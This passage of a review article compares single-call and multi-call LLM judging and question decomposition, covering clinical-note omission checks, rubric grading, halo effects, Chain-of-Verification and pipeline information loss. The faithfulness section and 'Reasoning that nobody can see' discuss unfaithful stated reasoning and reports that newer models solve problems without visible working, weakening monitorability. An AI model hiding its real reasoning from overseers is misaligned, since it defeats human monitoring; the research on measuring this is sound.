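Fox and colleagues compared two systems that list facts and then check them. In one, a pipeline, the first call extracts facts from the transcript without seeing the note. A second stage removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the severity of the rest. A third stage checks whether the note contains each fact, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

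The other system makes one call with the prompt that GEPA wrote, this time with a high reasoning setting and up to 12,000 tokens. The model lists the facts, checks them and gives the note a score, and any score below 10 counts as a flag.

| | Pipeline | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% (72 of 293) | 36.9% (108 of 293) |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% (3 of 112) | 6.2% (7 of 112) |
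| Notes missing a critical fact flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Discrimination, omissions | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Discrimination, added or altered content | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| Content of a flag | The missing fact, its severity and a transcript quote | A score below 10 |

In most comparisons between a pipeline and a single call, only the pipeline uses a checklist, so the effect of the checklist can't be separated from the effect of separate calls. Here both systems use a checklist. The single call still caught more omissions than any plain judge with a comparable false-alarm rate, so separate calls aren't necessary to improve on those judges.

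The checklist may not explain all of the improvement either, because the single call also had far more room to reason. On the held-back notes, a judge with the same reasoning allowance but no checklist instruction matched its discrimination, at 0.67. Fox and colleagues did not test whether that judge could also flag single notes reliably. A Gemini judge, whose reasoning cannot be turned off, caught 19% to 21% of omissions with a plain prompt, at false-alarm rates of 0.9% to 3.6%.

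The study also doesn't settle whether each fact needs its own call. In one place, the paper describes the checking stage of a simpler version of the pipeline as one call per note, and in another as one call per fact.

The results also do not show that either system is better overall. Any judge can catch more omissions by flagging more notes, and the single call had more than twice the pipeline's false-alarm rate. Adjusting the thresholds did not make the comparison fair. When the single call flagged only notes scoring below 9, it caught 14.3% of omissions and flagged 0.9% of clean notes. When the pipeline also flagged missing facts of medium severity, it caught 59.0% of omissions but flagged 35.7% of clean notes.

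Whether the single call or the pipeline is better depends partly on how common omissions are. If a hospital checked 1,000 notes and 100 had an omission, then at the measured rates the single call would catch about 12 more of those notes than the pipeline and raise about 32 more false alarms. If 500 had an omission, it would catch about 61 more and raise about 18 more false alarms. The pipeline's false alarms are also quicker to dismiss, because each flag includes the fact to look for.

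The difference in cost is smaller than it looks in the table. The 36.9% figure is based on three runs, with a note counted as flagged if at least two runs flagged it, and three runs would cost about $0.14. (Single runs caught 38.6% to 41.0%, with false alarms between 6.2% and 9.8%.) The pipeline's cost also falls to $0.14 if it can reuse its list of facts for several notes on the same consultation, as it could in the benchmark.

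The pipeline is also poor at detecting invented content. Its list of facts comes from the transcript, so an invented diagnosis does not lower the share of listed facts that the note covers. A hospital using the pipeline would therefore need a second judge for inventions, whereas the single call handled both omissions and inventions. Checking a draft claim by claim is instead poor at detecting omissions.

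### Omissions that defeat both systems

In 57 of the notes, Fox and colleagues removed the main statement of a fact but left a full restatement elsewhere. For example, a finding might be missing from the examination section but still appear in the assessment. The pipeline flagged none of these notes, and the single call flagged four (7%), about the same as its false-alarm rate. When no trace of the fact remained, the single call caught 53% of omissions.

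The restatement is enough to pass a check for whether the fact appears anywhere in the note. It is debatable whether such a note is deficient. Fox and colleagues argue that a doctor might have to read the whole note to find the fact, because the surviving statement was under a different heading in 90% of cases. They suggest checking each section separately but have not tested this.

Both systems also raised many more false alarms on notes from real products. Fox and colleagues ran them on 261 notes from their companion study, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). That study audited 565 notes by three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of them. The pipeline caught 52% of the notes with a verified omission and flagged 22% of those where the audit had found nothing. The single call caught 85% of the first group and flagged 44% of the second.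 With a stricter threshold, the single call caught 32% with 5% false alarms, but the researchers did not adjust the pipeline's rule.

Some of those false alarms may be real omissions that the researchers chose not to count. They accepted 9.3% of possible errors under strict instructions and 79.0% of the same ones under lenient instructions. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors in their audit, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits. Auditors have to decide what a note should include before they can count what it leaves out, and they do not agree on that.

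## Is it better to check one criterion per call or all of them together?

When the criteria are given as a list, missing verdicts are easy to spot. It is harder to establish whether a model judges a criterion more accurately when that criterion is the only one in the prompt. In the experiments so far, checking each criterion in a separate call has produced small gains or none when the criteria were independent, and sometimes large losses when they depended on one another.

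### Thirteen rules and 86 patients

The clearest early test, *Zero-Shot Clinical Trial Patient Matching with LLMs* (Wornow, Lozano and colleagues, 2024), also used 13 eligibility rules. GPT-4 decided which of the rules each of 86 diabetic patients met. Two medical experts had already labelled every patient. The researchers independently varied whether a prompt contained all the rules or one, and whether it contained all of a patient's notes or one. When each note had its own call, a further step combined the results into one verdict per rule.

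| Rules per call | Notes per call | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 | Micro-F1 | Calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 86 | $75 |
| All | One | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 377 | $133 |
| One | All | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1,118 | $781 |
| One | One | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 4,901 | $1,022 |

Precision is the share of "met" verdicts that were right, and recall is the share of rules patients actually met that GPT-4 marked as met. F1 combines the two. Micro-F1 pools all 1,118 decisions, while Macro-F1 gives each rule equal weight, so a rule that GPT-4 often gets wrong lowers Macro-F1 even if it has little effect on Micro-F1.

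With all the notes merged, giving each rule its own call raised Macro-F1 from 0.80 to 0.85 and Micro-F1 from 0.90 to 0.92, at about ten times the cost. Splitting the notes instead of the rules raised Macro-F1 to 0.81 and Micro-F1 to 0.93, for less than twice the cost. Splitting both ways cost the most and did no better than the best single split on either score. The two splits may relieve the same problem, since doing both should have helped more if they had removed different causes of error. Or judging notes one at a time may create new errors when the verdicts are combined.

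The splits also changed which mistakes GPT-4 made. Checking rules separately raised precision and slightly lowered recall, while checking notes separately raised recall from 0.87 to 0.92. Wornow and colleagues propose using the model to pre-screen patients, with staff reviewing those it accepts. Recall matters more then, because nobody would recheck a patient the model wrongly rejected. Splitting by note, the cheaper option, therefore suits this use better despite its lower Macro-F1.

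These differences are small. A change of 0.01 in Micro-F1 corresponds to roughly ten decisions. The labels are also uncertain. The two experts agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When clinicians reviewed a sample of GPT-4's reasons in cases where its verdict contradicted the label, they still judged 67% of the reasons fully correct.

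Defining the criteria more clearly helped more than either split. The benchmark's definitions were brief, so Wornow and colleagues rewrote them after studying some labelled patients from a separate training set. When each call checked all the criteria against one note, the new definitions raised GPT-4's Micro-F1 from 0.85 to 0.93.

The weaker GPT-3.5 gained more from separate rules, which raised its Macro-F1 from 0.53 to 0.63 when the notes were merged. The benefit may shrink as models improve, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and there appears to be no published repeat of the test on models from 2025 or 2026.

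### The halo effect

The usual argument for separate calls comes from research on human examiners. A teacher who dislikes an essay's spelling may also mark down its argument. Psychologists call this the halo effect, where one judgment or a general impression influences the rest. Something similar could happen when a model grades several criteria in one call, because its earlier verdicts are in its context when it writes the next. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives this as a reason why its grading software makes one call per criterion by default. Another reason is that a judge may confuse two qualities, such as accuracy and helpfulness, when it assesses them together.

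Halo is hard to measure because good writers tend to do well on everything, so high marks for both grammar and argument may be correct. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) used a statistical model to account for each essay's quality, each judge's severity and each criterion's difficulty, then measured how strongly the remaining score differences were correlated. The essays were practice for Brazil's national secondary school exam, which has five criteria. When six inexpensive models scored each criterion in a separate call, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases in five of the six models. Sunkavalli had not planned this test before collecting the main data and treats it as exploratory.

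People normally show some halo effect too. On two sets of English essays that trained raters had scored, no model showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two raters.

Reducing halo does not necessarily make scores more accurate, because a judge can assess each criterion independently and still be too harsh on all of them. Sunkavalli found large differences in severity among 12 models, whose average scores for the same essays differed by as much as 219 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000. To find out whether separate calls improve accuracy, researchers have to compare both designs with human verdicts.

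### Whole rubrics against single criteria

The largest of these comparisons is in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026). Three inexpensive models graded 1,021 items, including chemistry answers, learner essays and chatbot replies, on an average of about five criteria each. They graded every item twice using identically worded criteria, once with a separate call for each criterion (5,003 calls) and once with the whole rubric in one call.

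The items came in nine sets, so there were 27 comparisons between the two designs. The whole rubric was more accurate in 13, less accurate in 11 and equally accurate in 3. Only four differences had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero, two in each direction. After correction for the number of comparisons, two differences remained significant in the main test, and both favoured the whole rubric.

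| Model | Accuracy change with whole rubric, all sets | Accuracy change without the learner essays | Verdicts that differed between designs | Verdicts that differed when the whole-rubric calls were repeated | Cost of separate calls relative to whole rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +1.5 points | −0.5 points | 24% | 14% | 1.8 times |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +1.4 points | −0.7 points | 12% | 7% | 1.8 times |
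| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +0.3 points | +1.2 points | 23% | 12% | 1.2 times |

Much of the difference between the designs was ordinary variation, since repeating identical calls for a tenth of the items changed about half as many verdicts as switching designs did. Switching changed some verdicts beyond that, but it made them worse about as often as it made them better.

Both significant gains were on the learner essays, where accuracy was low. Luna's accuracy rose from 14% to 20% and Gemini's from 30% to 36%, while human raters matched the consensus of their colleagues 51% of the time. On average, Luna scored these essays 1.28 levels too low with one criterion per call and 1.05 levels too low with the whole rubric. Its accuracy rose on syntax, from 13% to 31%, but fell on cohesion, from 45% to 33%. The gain may therefore come from less harsh scoring more than from better reading. A little halo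 may also help a model match human labels, because human raters show halo too, but neither study tested this.

Luna used half as many reasoning tokens in total when it graded the whole rubric at once, and the other two models used about a third fewer. Li and colleagues measured a similar drop in reasoning per task, but here the drop did little harm to accuracy. Judging a short text on five criteria may not need much reasoning.

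Checking the whole rubric in one call also caused very few omissions. The prompt gave every criterion an identifier and required a verdict under each one. All of Luna's and Gemini's replies were complete, and DeepSeek left out one verdict and gave another twice. Failed calls lost more verdicts, because each one lost every verdict on an item. DeepSeek lost 24 verdicts to five failed calls, compared with nine verdicts to nine failed calls when each call checked one criterion.

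These results apply best to short rubrics. The set with the most criteria had ten per item but only 25 items, and the models' accuracy on it changed by −2.6 to +3.0 points. Results could differ for a rubric with 40 criteria.

A smaller test slightly favoured separate scoring. In *RPC-Bench*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GLM-4-Plus grade answers about research papers for correctness, completeness and conciseness, then compared its scores with human preferences. When the prompt included the paper's title and abstract, average agreement was 0.841 with separate scoring and 0.835 with joint scoring. They suggest that separate scoring stops one unusual score from affecting the others. The difference alone is too small to justify three times as many calls.

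### Why the extra cost varies

Checking each criterion in a separate call cost ten times as much in the trial-matching experiment but less than twice as much in the rubric experiment. The patient's notes made up much of the trial-matching prompt, and GPT-4 had to process them 13 times. The rubric experiment used shorter texts, and most of its cost came from the models' output, which includes a verdict and an explanation for every criterion whether the criteria are checked separately or together.

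Prompt caching reduced the cost difference further for two of the models. Some providers charge less for the opening of a prompt if they recently processed another prompt with the same opening. Rao and Callison-Burch's prompts put the criterion before the text, so the discount covered only the standard instructions in almost all of Luna's calls. A hospital could put the patient's record first and the rule last, so that the 13 prompts share a much longer opening. This could make separate calls considerably cheaper.

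### Splitting inside one call

A developer can also ask a model to divide the work within a single call, and what it divides can matter a great deal. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared four such designs. In each, the model received a question, a reference answer and an answer to judge, and was asked whether the reference supported that answer fully, partly or not at all. An answer that left out part of the reference counted as partly supported.

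In the first design, the model had to list the claims in the answer and check each against the reference. In the second, it had to list the claims in the reference and check whether the answer covered them. The third combined both tasks. The fourth used a holistic rubric that named qualities such as correctness and completeness, and the model was instructed not to break the answer into claims. The four sets of instructions were about equally detailed.

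The designs differed most on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need several answers. Zhang made incomplete responses by keeping only half of the benchmark's answers to each question. The table shows how many of these 200 responses each model recognised as only partly supported.

| What the model listed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite | Tokens compared with the holistic rubric |
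|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in the answer | 55.5% | 16% | 12.5% | 16% to 19% more |
| No claims (holistic rubric) | 70% | 46.5% | 45.5% | |
| Claims in the reference | 95% | 87% | 74.5% | 28% to 29% more |
| Claims in both | 80% | 61% | 52% | 71% to 74% more |

Splitting the answer into claims did worse than not splitting, because every claim in an incomplete answer can be true, so checking them can miss what was left out. Splitting the reference did much better, since its claims gave the model a checklist it would otherwise have to write. Splitting both used the most tokens but did worse than splitting only the reference.

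The prompt for splitting the answer did not mention completeness, which could have put it at a disadvantage. Zhang therefore tested a version that did, using 50 of the ASQA answers. Opus judged 78% of them correctly, the same as before, compared with 88% to 94% for three versions of the holistic rubric.

Splitting the answer into individual claims worked better than the holistic rubric on TruthfulQA, where the bad answers were common misconceptions. Checking claims individually is a natural way to find a contradiction. All four models tested were at least as accurate with the split as with the holistic rubric, and two were significantly more accurate.

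The large advantage of splitting the reference depends on counting every incomplete answer as wrong. Zhang also labelled 60 answers by hand and accepted nine of the incomplete ASQA answers as fully supported, because what they said was correct. With those labels, splitting the answer came out slightly ahead for every model and splitting the reference came last. GPT-4.1 got 54 right when it split the answer, 53 with the holistic rubric and 51 when it split the reference. In another test, on answers written by other models, splitting the reference led models to reject most of the answers that Zhang had provisionally labelled complete. Some of those answers may have been incomplete, since nobody had checked them.

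Zhang's experiment used only single calls, so it does not show whether putting each claim in its own call would add anything.

### When related tasks help one another

Splitting can also remove information that would have helped. *Multi-Task Inference* (Son, Baek and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 5,000 problems, each made up of two or three related tasks. The model either did every task in a single call or did each task in its own call, with the second call receiving the answer from the first. GPT-4 got every part right in 42.9% of problems with a single call and 30.8% with separate calls. Llama 2 70B improved from 8.7% to 18.0%.

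The single call helped most when each task led to the next, raising GPT-4's score from 25.8% to 43.2%. When the tasks shared a subject but did not have to be done in order, the score rose from 35.7% to 42.5%. Having more work in the prompt does not explain the improvement, because when Son and colleagues put the same task from several unrelated problems into one call, GPT-4 scored 32.2%, close to its result with separate calls.

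The researchers suspected that seeing the later task helped models with the earlier one, so they added the second task's instruction to the first call. On problems whose tasks had to be done in order, this raised the 13-billion-parameter Tulu model's accuracy on the first task from 15.7% to 25.3%, but it raised GPT-3.5's only from 44.6% to 46.3%. On the other problems, it made three of four models slightly worse.

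Some of the benefit of a single call may have come from making the expected answer clearer. Son and colleagues read 107 cases that GPT-4 solved only with a single call. In 25% of them, the separate call had given no answer, and in 8% it had given several. In the single call, the later task implied that there was one answer, so GPT-4 chose one. GPT-4 clearly used information from the later task in 6% of cases and planned ahead in 3%, while 58% fitted no pattern. A developer could probably recover part of the benefit with separate calls by specifying the form of the answer in the first prompt.

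The result did not hold for every model or task. The 30-billion-parameter Tulu model scored 6.8% with separate calls and 3.0% with one. On translation and summarising tasks, where the second task gives little information about the first, smaller models generally did better with separate calls and GPT-4 did about equally well either way. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the size of the effect may be quite different now.

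### When criteria can be separated

Separate calls reduce accuracy most when the answers constrain one another. Wang, Kodner and Rambow (2024), in *Exploring the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs Handling Multiple Problems at once*, gave seven models lists of short texts to sort into classes, such as positive and negative reviews. When the models picked out the texts for one class per call, their accuracy was 19.9 percentage points lower than when they handled all the classes in a single call. With separate calls, they more often put a text in two classes or in none, because each call was made without the answers from the others.

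Accuracy was 32 points higher when a single call asked for the class of each text in turn than when each class had its own call. Giving each text its own call raised accuracy only about 3 points more, from 72.3% to 75.5%. Each text has its own answer, so these calls could not contradict each other. All of these models are now old, but stronger models given one class per call would still lack the answers from the other calls.

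The same problem could arise if a hospital wanted to grade a patient's heart failure as mild, moderate or severe. With a separate call for each grade, the results could include two yeses or none. A single call that had to choose one grade would avoid this inconsistency, though the grade could still be wrong.

Some criteria matter only if another one is met. A rubric might give one point for the right diagnosis and another for a treatment that fits it. If the diagnosis is wrong, a separate call given only the second criterion may still award a point for a sensible treatment of the wrong disease. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading with rubrics, warns that adding up scores without accounting for such links gives false credit. But checking all the criteria in one call is also risky, since the survey reports that more criteria create more ways for them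 to interfere with each other. When the link is simple, the two criteria can still have separate calls, and a program can withhold the second point whenever the first verdict is no.

Most of the hospital's 13 rules are easy to check separately, except any that depend on the same uncertain fact. Suppose one rule requires a heart attack within the past six months and another excludes patients who had one within the past month. If one call dates the heart attack to January and another dates it to April, the two verdicts may be inconsistent. The hospital could check those two rules in one call, or establish the date first and supply it to both calls. It could then decide whether to separate the other 11 rules by testing separate and combined calls on patients whose eligibility it already knows.

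## Does answering sub-questions in separate calls reduce invented reasoning?

The hospital's 13 rules come as a ready-made list, but a developer or the model has to break other questions into sub-questions. For example, to work out whether The Shins formed before Paramore, a model needs to know when each band formed and compare the dates.

A model can invent reasoning by including a false step, such as a wrong date, or by writing steps that had no effect on its answer. In experiments from 2023, answering sub-questions in separate calls reduced both problems, though it sometimes lowered accuracy. In a 2026 study of newer models, separate calls improved accuracy for weaker models but not for the strongest ones.

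### From least-to-most prompting to Chain-of-Verification

In chain-of-thought prompting, a model reasons step by step in one response, often after seeing worked examples. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) found that the approach often failed on problems harder than the examples. In their method, the model first divides a problem into easier subproblems and then solves them in order. Each prompt includes the earlier subproblems and their answers.

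One test was to join the last letters of a list of words, so that "think, machine, learning" gives "keg". With 12 words, a version of GPT-3 got 74% of lists right with least-to-most prompting and 32% with chain of thought. Giving the chain-of-thought prompt more examples raised its score only to 38%. In most of the remaining least-to-most errors, the model dropped or added letters while joining them, so splitting the task did not prevent omissions at that step.

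*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) separated the work further. One prompt plans the sub-tasks, and each type of sub-task has its own prompt with its own examples. A sub-task can also be split again or handed to an ordinary program, such as a search engine. On a similar letter-joining task, this method stayed close to 100% accurate as the lists grew, while a single prompt that spelled out the same procedure did worse, so the procedure alone does not explain the gain. But the separate prompts also had room for more examples of the hard steps, which may have helped as much as the separation did.

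Chain-of-Verification uses separate calls to check a draft. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, divided the method into four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer, such as a list of politicians born in New York that includes Hillary Clinton.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions to check it, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
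3. It answers those questions without seeing the draft, and says Chicago.
4. It compares the answers with the draft and writes a corrected list without Clinton.

The third step leaves the draft out of the prompt because a model tends to repeat its own false claims when the prompt includes them. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this by varying what the prompt included when Llama 65B, an early open model, answered the checking questions.

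| Test | No checking | Draft visible during checking | Draft hidden, one call for all questions | Draft hidden, one call per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of people by profession and birthplace, entries correct | 17% | 29% | 36% | 32% |
| Lists from Wikipedia categories, entries correct | 12% | 15% | 21% | 22% |
| Biographies, factual accuracy score | 55.9 | 60.8 | Not tested | 63.7 |

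Hiding the draft helped in every test, but giving each question its own call made little further difference on the lists. For the biographies, extra calls that compared each answer with the draft raised the score to 71.4.

As with snowballing errors, Llama often got a fact right when asked about it separately. It answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly, but only about 17% of the entries in its first set of lists were correct. It did better with open questions than with yes-or-no questions, which may lead it to agree.

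Checking made the lists more accurate partly by making them much shorter, and it removed some correct entries along with the wrong ones. In the best version for the first set of lists, the average number of wrong entries fell from 2.95 to 0.68, while the average number of correct entries fell from 0.59 to 0.38.

### Does the stated reasoning drive the answer?

A model's reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Unfaithful reasoning can be a fabrication even when every sentence in it is true, because it describes work that did not produce the answer. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three methods on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, using a model with the same base as Claude 1.3.

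With chain of thought, the model reasoned freely in one call. With chain-of-thought decomposition, it wrote sub-questions and answered them, still in one call. With factored decomposition, it answered each sub-question in a separate call, and a final call used those answers to choose an option.

Nobody can observe a model's true reasoning directly, so the researchers altered the written reasoning and checked whether the final answer changed. In one test, they cut the reasoning short at each step. In another, they had the model insert a mistake, such as a wrong date for The Shins, and continue from there. If the answer stayed the same, the model may not have been using the written reasoning.

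The researchers also biased the prompts in two ways. In one test, the user suggested a wrong answer. In the other, the correct option in every worked example was A. The model never mentioned these influences in the reasoning they read, so a drop in accuracy meant something outside the stated reasoning had affected the answer.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one call | Sub-questions in separate calls |
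|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy change after a wrong suggestion | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
| Accuracy change when every example had answer A | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |

Separate calls gave the most faithful reasoning overall but the lowest accuracy of the three methods. The model scored 79.7% with worked examples but no reasoning, and separate calls kept only about a third of the accuracy that chain of thought added to that baseline. Part of the loss probably came from sub-questions that made no sense without the original question.

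The table also suggests that most of the increase in sensitivity to planted mistakes came from writing sub-questions, even in one call. Resistance to the user's suggestion seems to have come from separate calls, because a call containing only the question of when The Shins formed does not include the suggestion.

These tests measure whether the stated reasoning influences the final answer, not whether that reasoning is true. If a separate call invents a date and the final call relies on it, the reasoning is faithful but the answer may be wrong. The planted-mistake test can also penalise good reasoning, since a model that notices the mistake and corrects it will keep its original answer.

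### Reasoning that nobody can see

The 2023 model was more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, so its answers depended at least partly on the text. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

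In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's announcement, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

This could reduce the benefit that Radhakrishnan and colleagues found. Separate calls still leave a record of each sub-answer, which a person can check. But if the final call contains the original question and the model can solve it without writing out its reasoning, the model may ignore the sub-answers. Repeating the planted-mistake test on such a model would show whether it does.

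### One question, three methods

Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, tested whether splitting a question into sub-questions still makes answers more accurate. They gave nine models 1,433 questions from six datasets. Each question required several facts, and the models had to answer from memory, without documents or a search engine. The researchers checked every set of sub-questions by hand, so bad sub-questions could not explain a wrong answer.

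One question is about two baseball players, the one with the highest slugging percentage in Major League Baseball in 1954 and the first African American to play in the league. The model has to calculate how many more career home runs the slugging leader hit than the other player.

With the direct method, the model receives only the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 142, which is wrong.

With a plan in one call, the prompt also lists the sub-questions, and the model answers them all in one response. Gemini named Willie Mays, with 660 home runs, and Jackie Robinson, with 141, then subtracted to get 519, the right answer.

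With separate calls, the first prompt contains only the question of who had the highest slugging percentage in 1954. If the model answers Willie Mays, the software inserts that name into the next question, how many home runs Willie Mays hit, and sends it in a new call. It handles the remaining steps the same way. In the last call, the model receives the original question with all the sub-answers and gives the final answer.

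The table shows average accuracy for seven of the nine models, with equal weight for each set of questions.

| Model | Direct | Plan in one call | Separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 17% | 27% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32% | 43% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40% | 52% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 71% | 67% |
| GPT-5.1 | 73% | 73% | 69% |

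The gains were large for models with up to about 70 billion parameters. On Bamboogle, Qwen2.5 72B's accuracy rose from 32% to 61% with separate calls. The three strongest models gained almost nothing from a plan, and separate calls made them less accurate on average. GPT-5.1's largest loss was on MuSiQue, where its accuracy fell from 54% to 46%.

Most of the benefit for the smaller models came from the plan, since Llama 3.1 8B was the only model that did clearly better with separate calls than with a plan in one call. Some of that benefit may instead have come from worked examples, which the plan prompts included and the direct prompts lacked.

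Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the strongest models gain little because they have already learned to work through the steps themselves. The prompts may also have contributed to the difference between models. The direct prompt asked for only the answer on a single line, which left little room for written steps, but GPT-5.1 could still reason before answering because it ran with a medium reasoning setting. The study did not include a comparison with ordinary chain of thought, which would show how much the smaller models gained just from having room to reason.

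### Why splitting cannot supply missing knowledge

A plan lists the facts the model needs to find but does not supply them. Another question was when the cover artist of *The Savage Frontier* was born. Asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right date, in 1948. With the plan, it named the wrong artist, Keith Parkinson, and gave a date in 1958. Separate calls would not have helped, because the second call would have been only about when Keith Parkinson was born.

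Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the model reaches correct direct answers like this one through shortcuts, producing the final fact without being able to recall the facts that lead to it. Splitting the question removes the shortcut and reveals that the model can't recall those facts.

Chain-of-Verification has the same limit. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the method can confirm wrong answers when the model has no outside data. In the biography test by Dhuliawala and colleagues, a system that could search for information still did better than Chain-of-Verification on very rare facts.

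Madhwal and colleagues also counted how often the plan changed the result. For GPT-5.1, the plan corrected a wrong direct answer in 15% of cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 18%. In the remaining 67%, both answers were wrong. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost the same.

The paper describes these as cases where the two answers disagreed, but its other figures suggest that they include every question that at least one method got wrong. On the Mintaka set, GPT-5.1's two answers disagreed on about 19 questions, while the percentages fit a total of 47 questions. If the percentages do cover this larger group, the plan corrected about a fifth of GPT-5.1's direct errors, and both answers were wrong in roughly half of the disagreements, not two thirds.

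### Using disagreement as a reason to abstain

Even when splitting a question does not improve the answer, it can show that the answer is unreliable, because a model that is guessing is more likely to contradict itself. Madhwal and colleagues therefore propose asking the question both directly and through sub-questions, using another model to judge whether the two answers mean the same thing, and replacing the answer with "I don't know" if they conflict.

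GPT-5.1 got 19 of Bamboogle's 123 questions wrong when answering directly. Its answer with the plan differed from its direct answer on 14 questions, and the direct answer was wrong on 12 of them. Abstaining on those 14 would give up two right answers but raise accuracy on the questions it answered from 85% to 94%. Asking GPT-5.1 whether it was sure caught only 7 of the 19 errors.

The method misses errors that the model makes both ways. On Mintaka, it caught about 13 of GPT-5.1's 41 errors. On CRAG, another of the six datasets, asking "are you sure?" had an F1 of 0.66, compared with 0.53 for the method. Abstaining when either test flagged the answer scored highest, at 0.75.

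Repeating the direct question might work as well as splitting it. Madhwal and colleagues asked the same question seven times and accepted any answer that appeared at least four times. This lenient rule caught few errors. Repetition did much better when they chose the best cutoff for each case, which usually required six or seven matching answers. Averaged over three sets, its F1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.67, against 0.61 for disagreement with the plan. For Llama 3.3 70B, disagreement with the plan still scored much higher, at 0.89 against 0.67. Choosing the cutoff on the test questions favoured repetition, so the small difference for Gemini does not show that repetition is better.

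Comparing a direct answer with a planned one used 5.6 times as many tokens as a direct answer alone, and comparing it with an answer from separate calls used 5.9 times as many. Asking "are you sure?" used only 1.3 times as many. The comparison also needs a sound plan. Of the Qwen2.5 72B plans that the researchers checked, 103 of 120 were usable.

A hospital could compare the verdicts from a single call with those from separate calls and have staff review any patient whose verdicts differ. Its model would have the patient's record, so these error rates, which are for answers from memory, may not apply. As with voting over very small steps, the comparison would miss an error that recurs in every call.

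## What is lost when one step hands its work to the next?

In a pipeline, a later call may receive only the text that the previous call produced. If that text leaves something out, the later call has to proceed without it or rely on a guess.

In one word problem, Maya has 40 stamps, 15 more than Tom, and Ana has twice as many as Tom. How many does Ana have? Tom has 25, so Ana has 50.

Suppose the first call lists the quantities and the question as "Maya's stamps: 40; difference: 15; multiple: 2; find Ana's stamps". Every entry is correct, but the list no longer shows who has more stamps or whose number to double. When the second call turns the list into arithmetic, the model may assume that Tom has 15 more than Maya and write 2 × (40 + 15). A third call correctly calculates this as 110.

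The omission in the first call led to a fabrication in the second, since nothing in the problem supports the claim that Tom has more stamps. A reviewer would need the original problem to find the mistake, because the second call's output doesn't contradict its input.

### The decomposition tax

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured how much accuracy pipelines lose this way. They tested 21 open-weight models with 1 to 24 billion parameters on 200 problems from each of two benchmarks, GSM-Hard (school word problems with awkward numbers) and MATH-500 (competition problems). Their main pipeline had four steps. The first listed the quantities and the question, the second wrote the arithmetic expression, and the last gave the answer in a fixed format.

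Each pipeline had two versions. In the strict version, every step after the first received only the previous step's output. In the re-grounded version, every step also received the original problem. Both versions used the same model, step instructions and output length limit. The decomposition tax is the re-grounded version's accuracy minus the strict version's.

The largest tax in the main set of tests was 40.5 percentage points, for gemma-3-12B on MATH-500. The table compares gemma-3-12B with the three newest models in the study on the same benchmark.

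| Model | Strict pipeline | Re-grounded pipeline | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12B | 15.0% | 55.5% | 79.5% |
| gemma-4-12B | 45.0% | 82.0% | 86.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5% | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 55.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

The tax was clearly above zero for 17 of the 20 models on MATH-500 and for 16 on GSM-Hard. One model's context window was too short for the standard test. Where a single call beat the strict pipeline by more than 5 points, re-grounding typically recovered 63% of the gap. Even so, a re-grounded pipeline was usually worse than a single call. In 104 comparisons using the four-step design, it beat the single call only 17 times and was 12 points less accurate on average.

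These results help explain why accuracy fell when Radhakrishnan and colleagues moved sub-questions into separate calls. That move changed both the number of calls and the information each call received. Bu and colleagues changed only the information, and that change accounted for most of the damage.

### Extra words or the missing problem?

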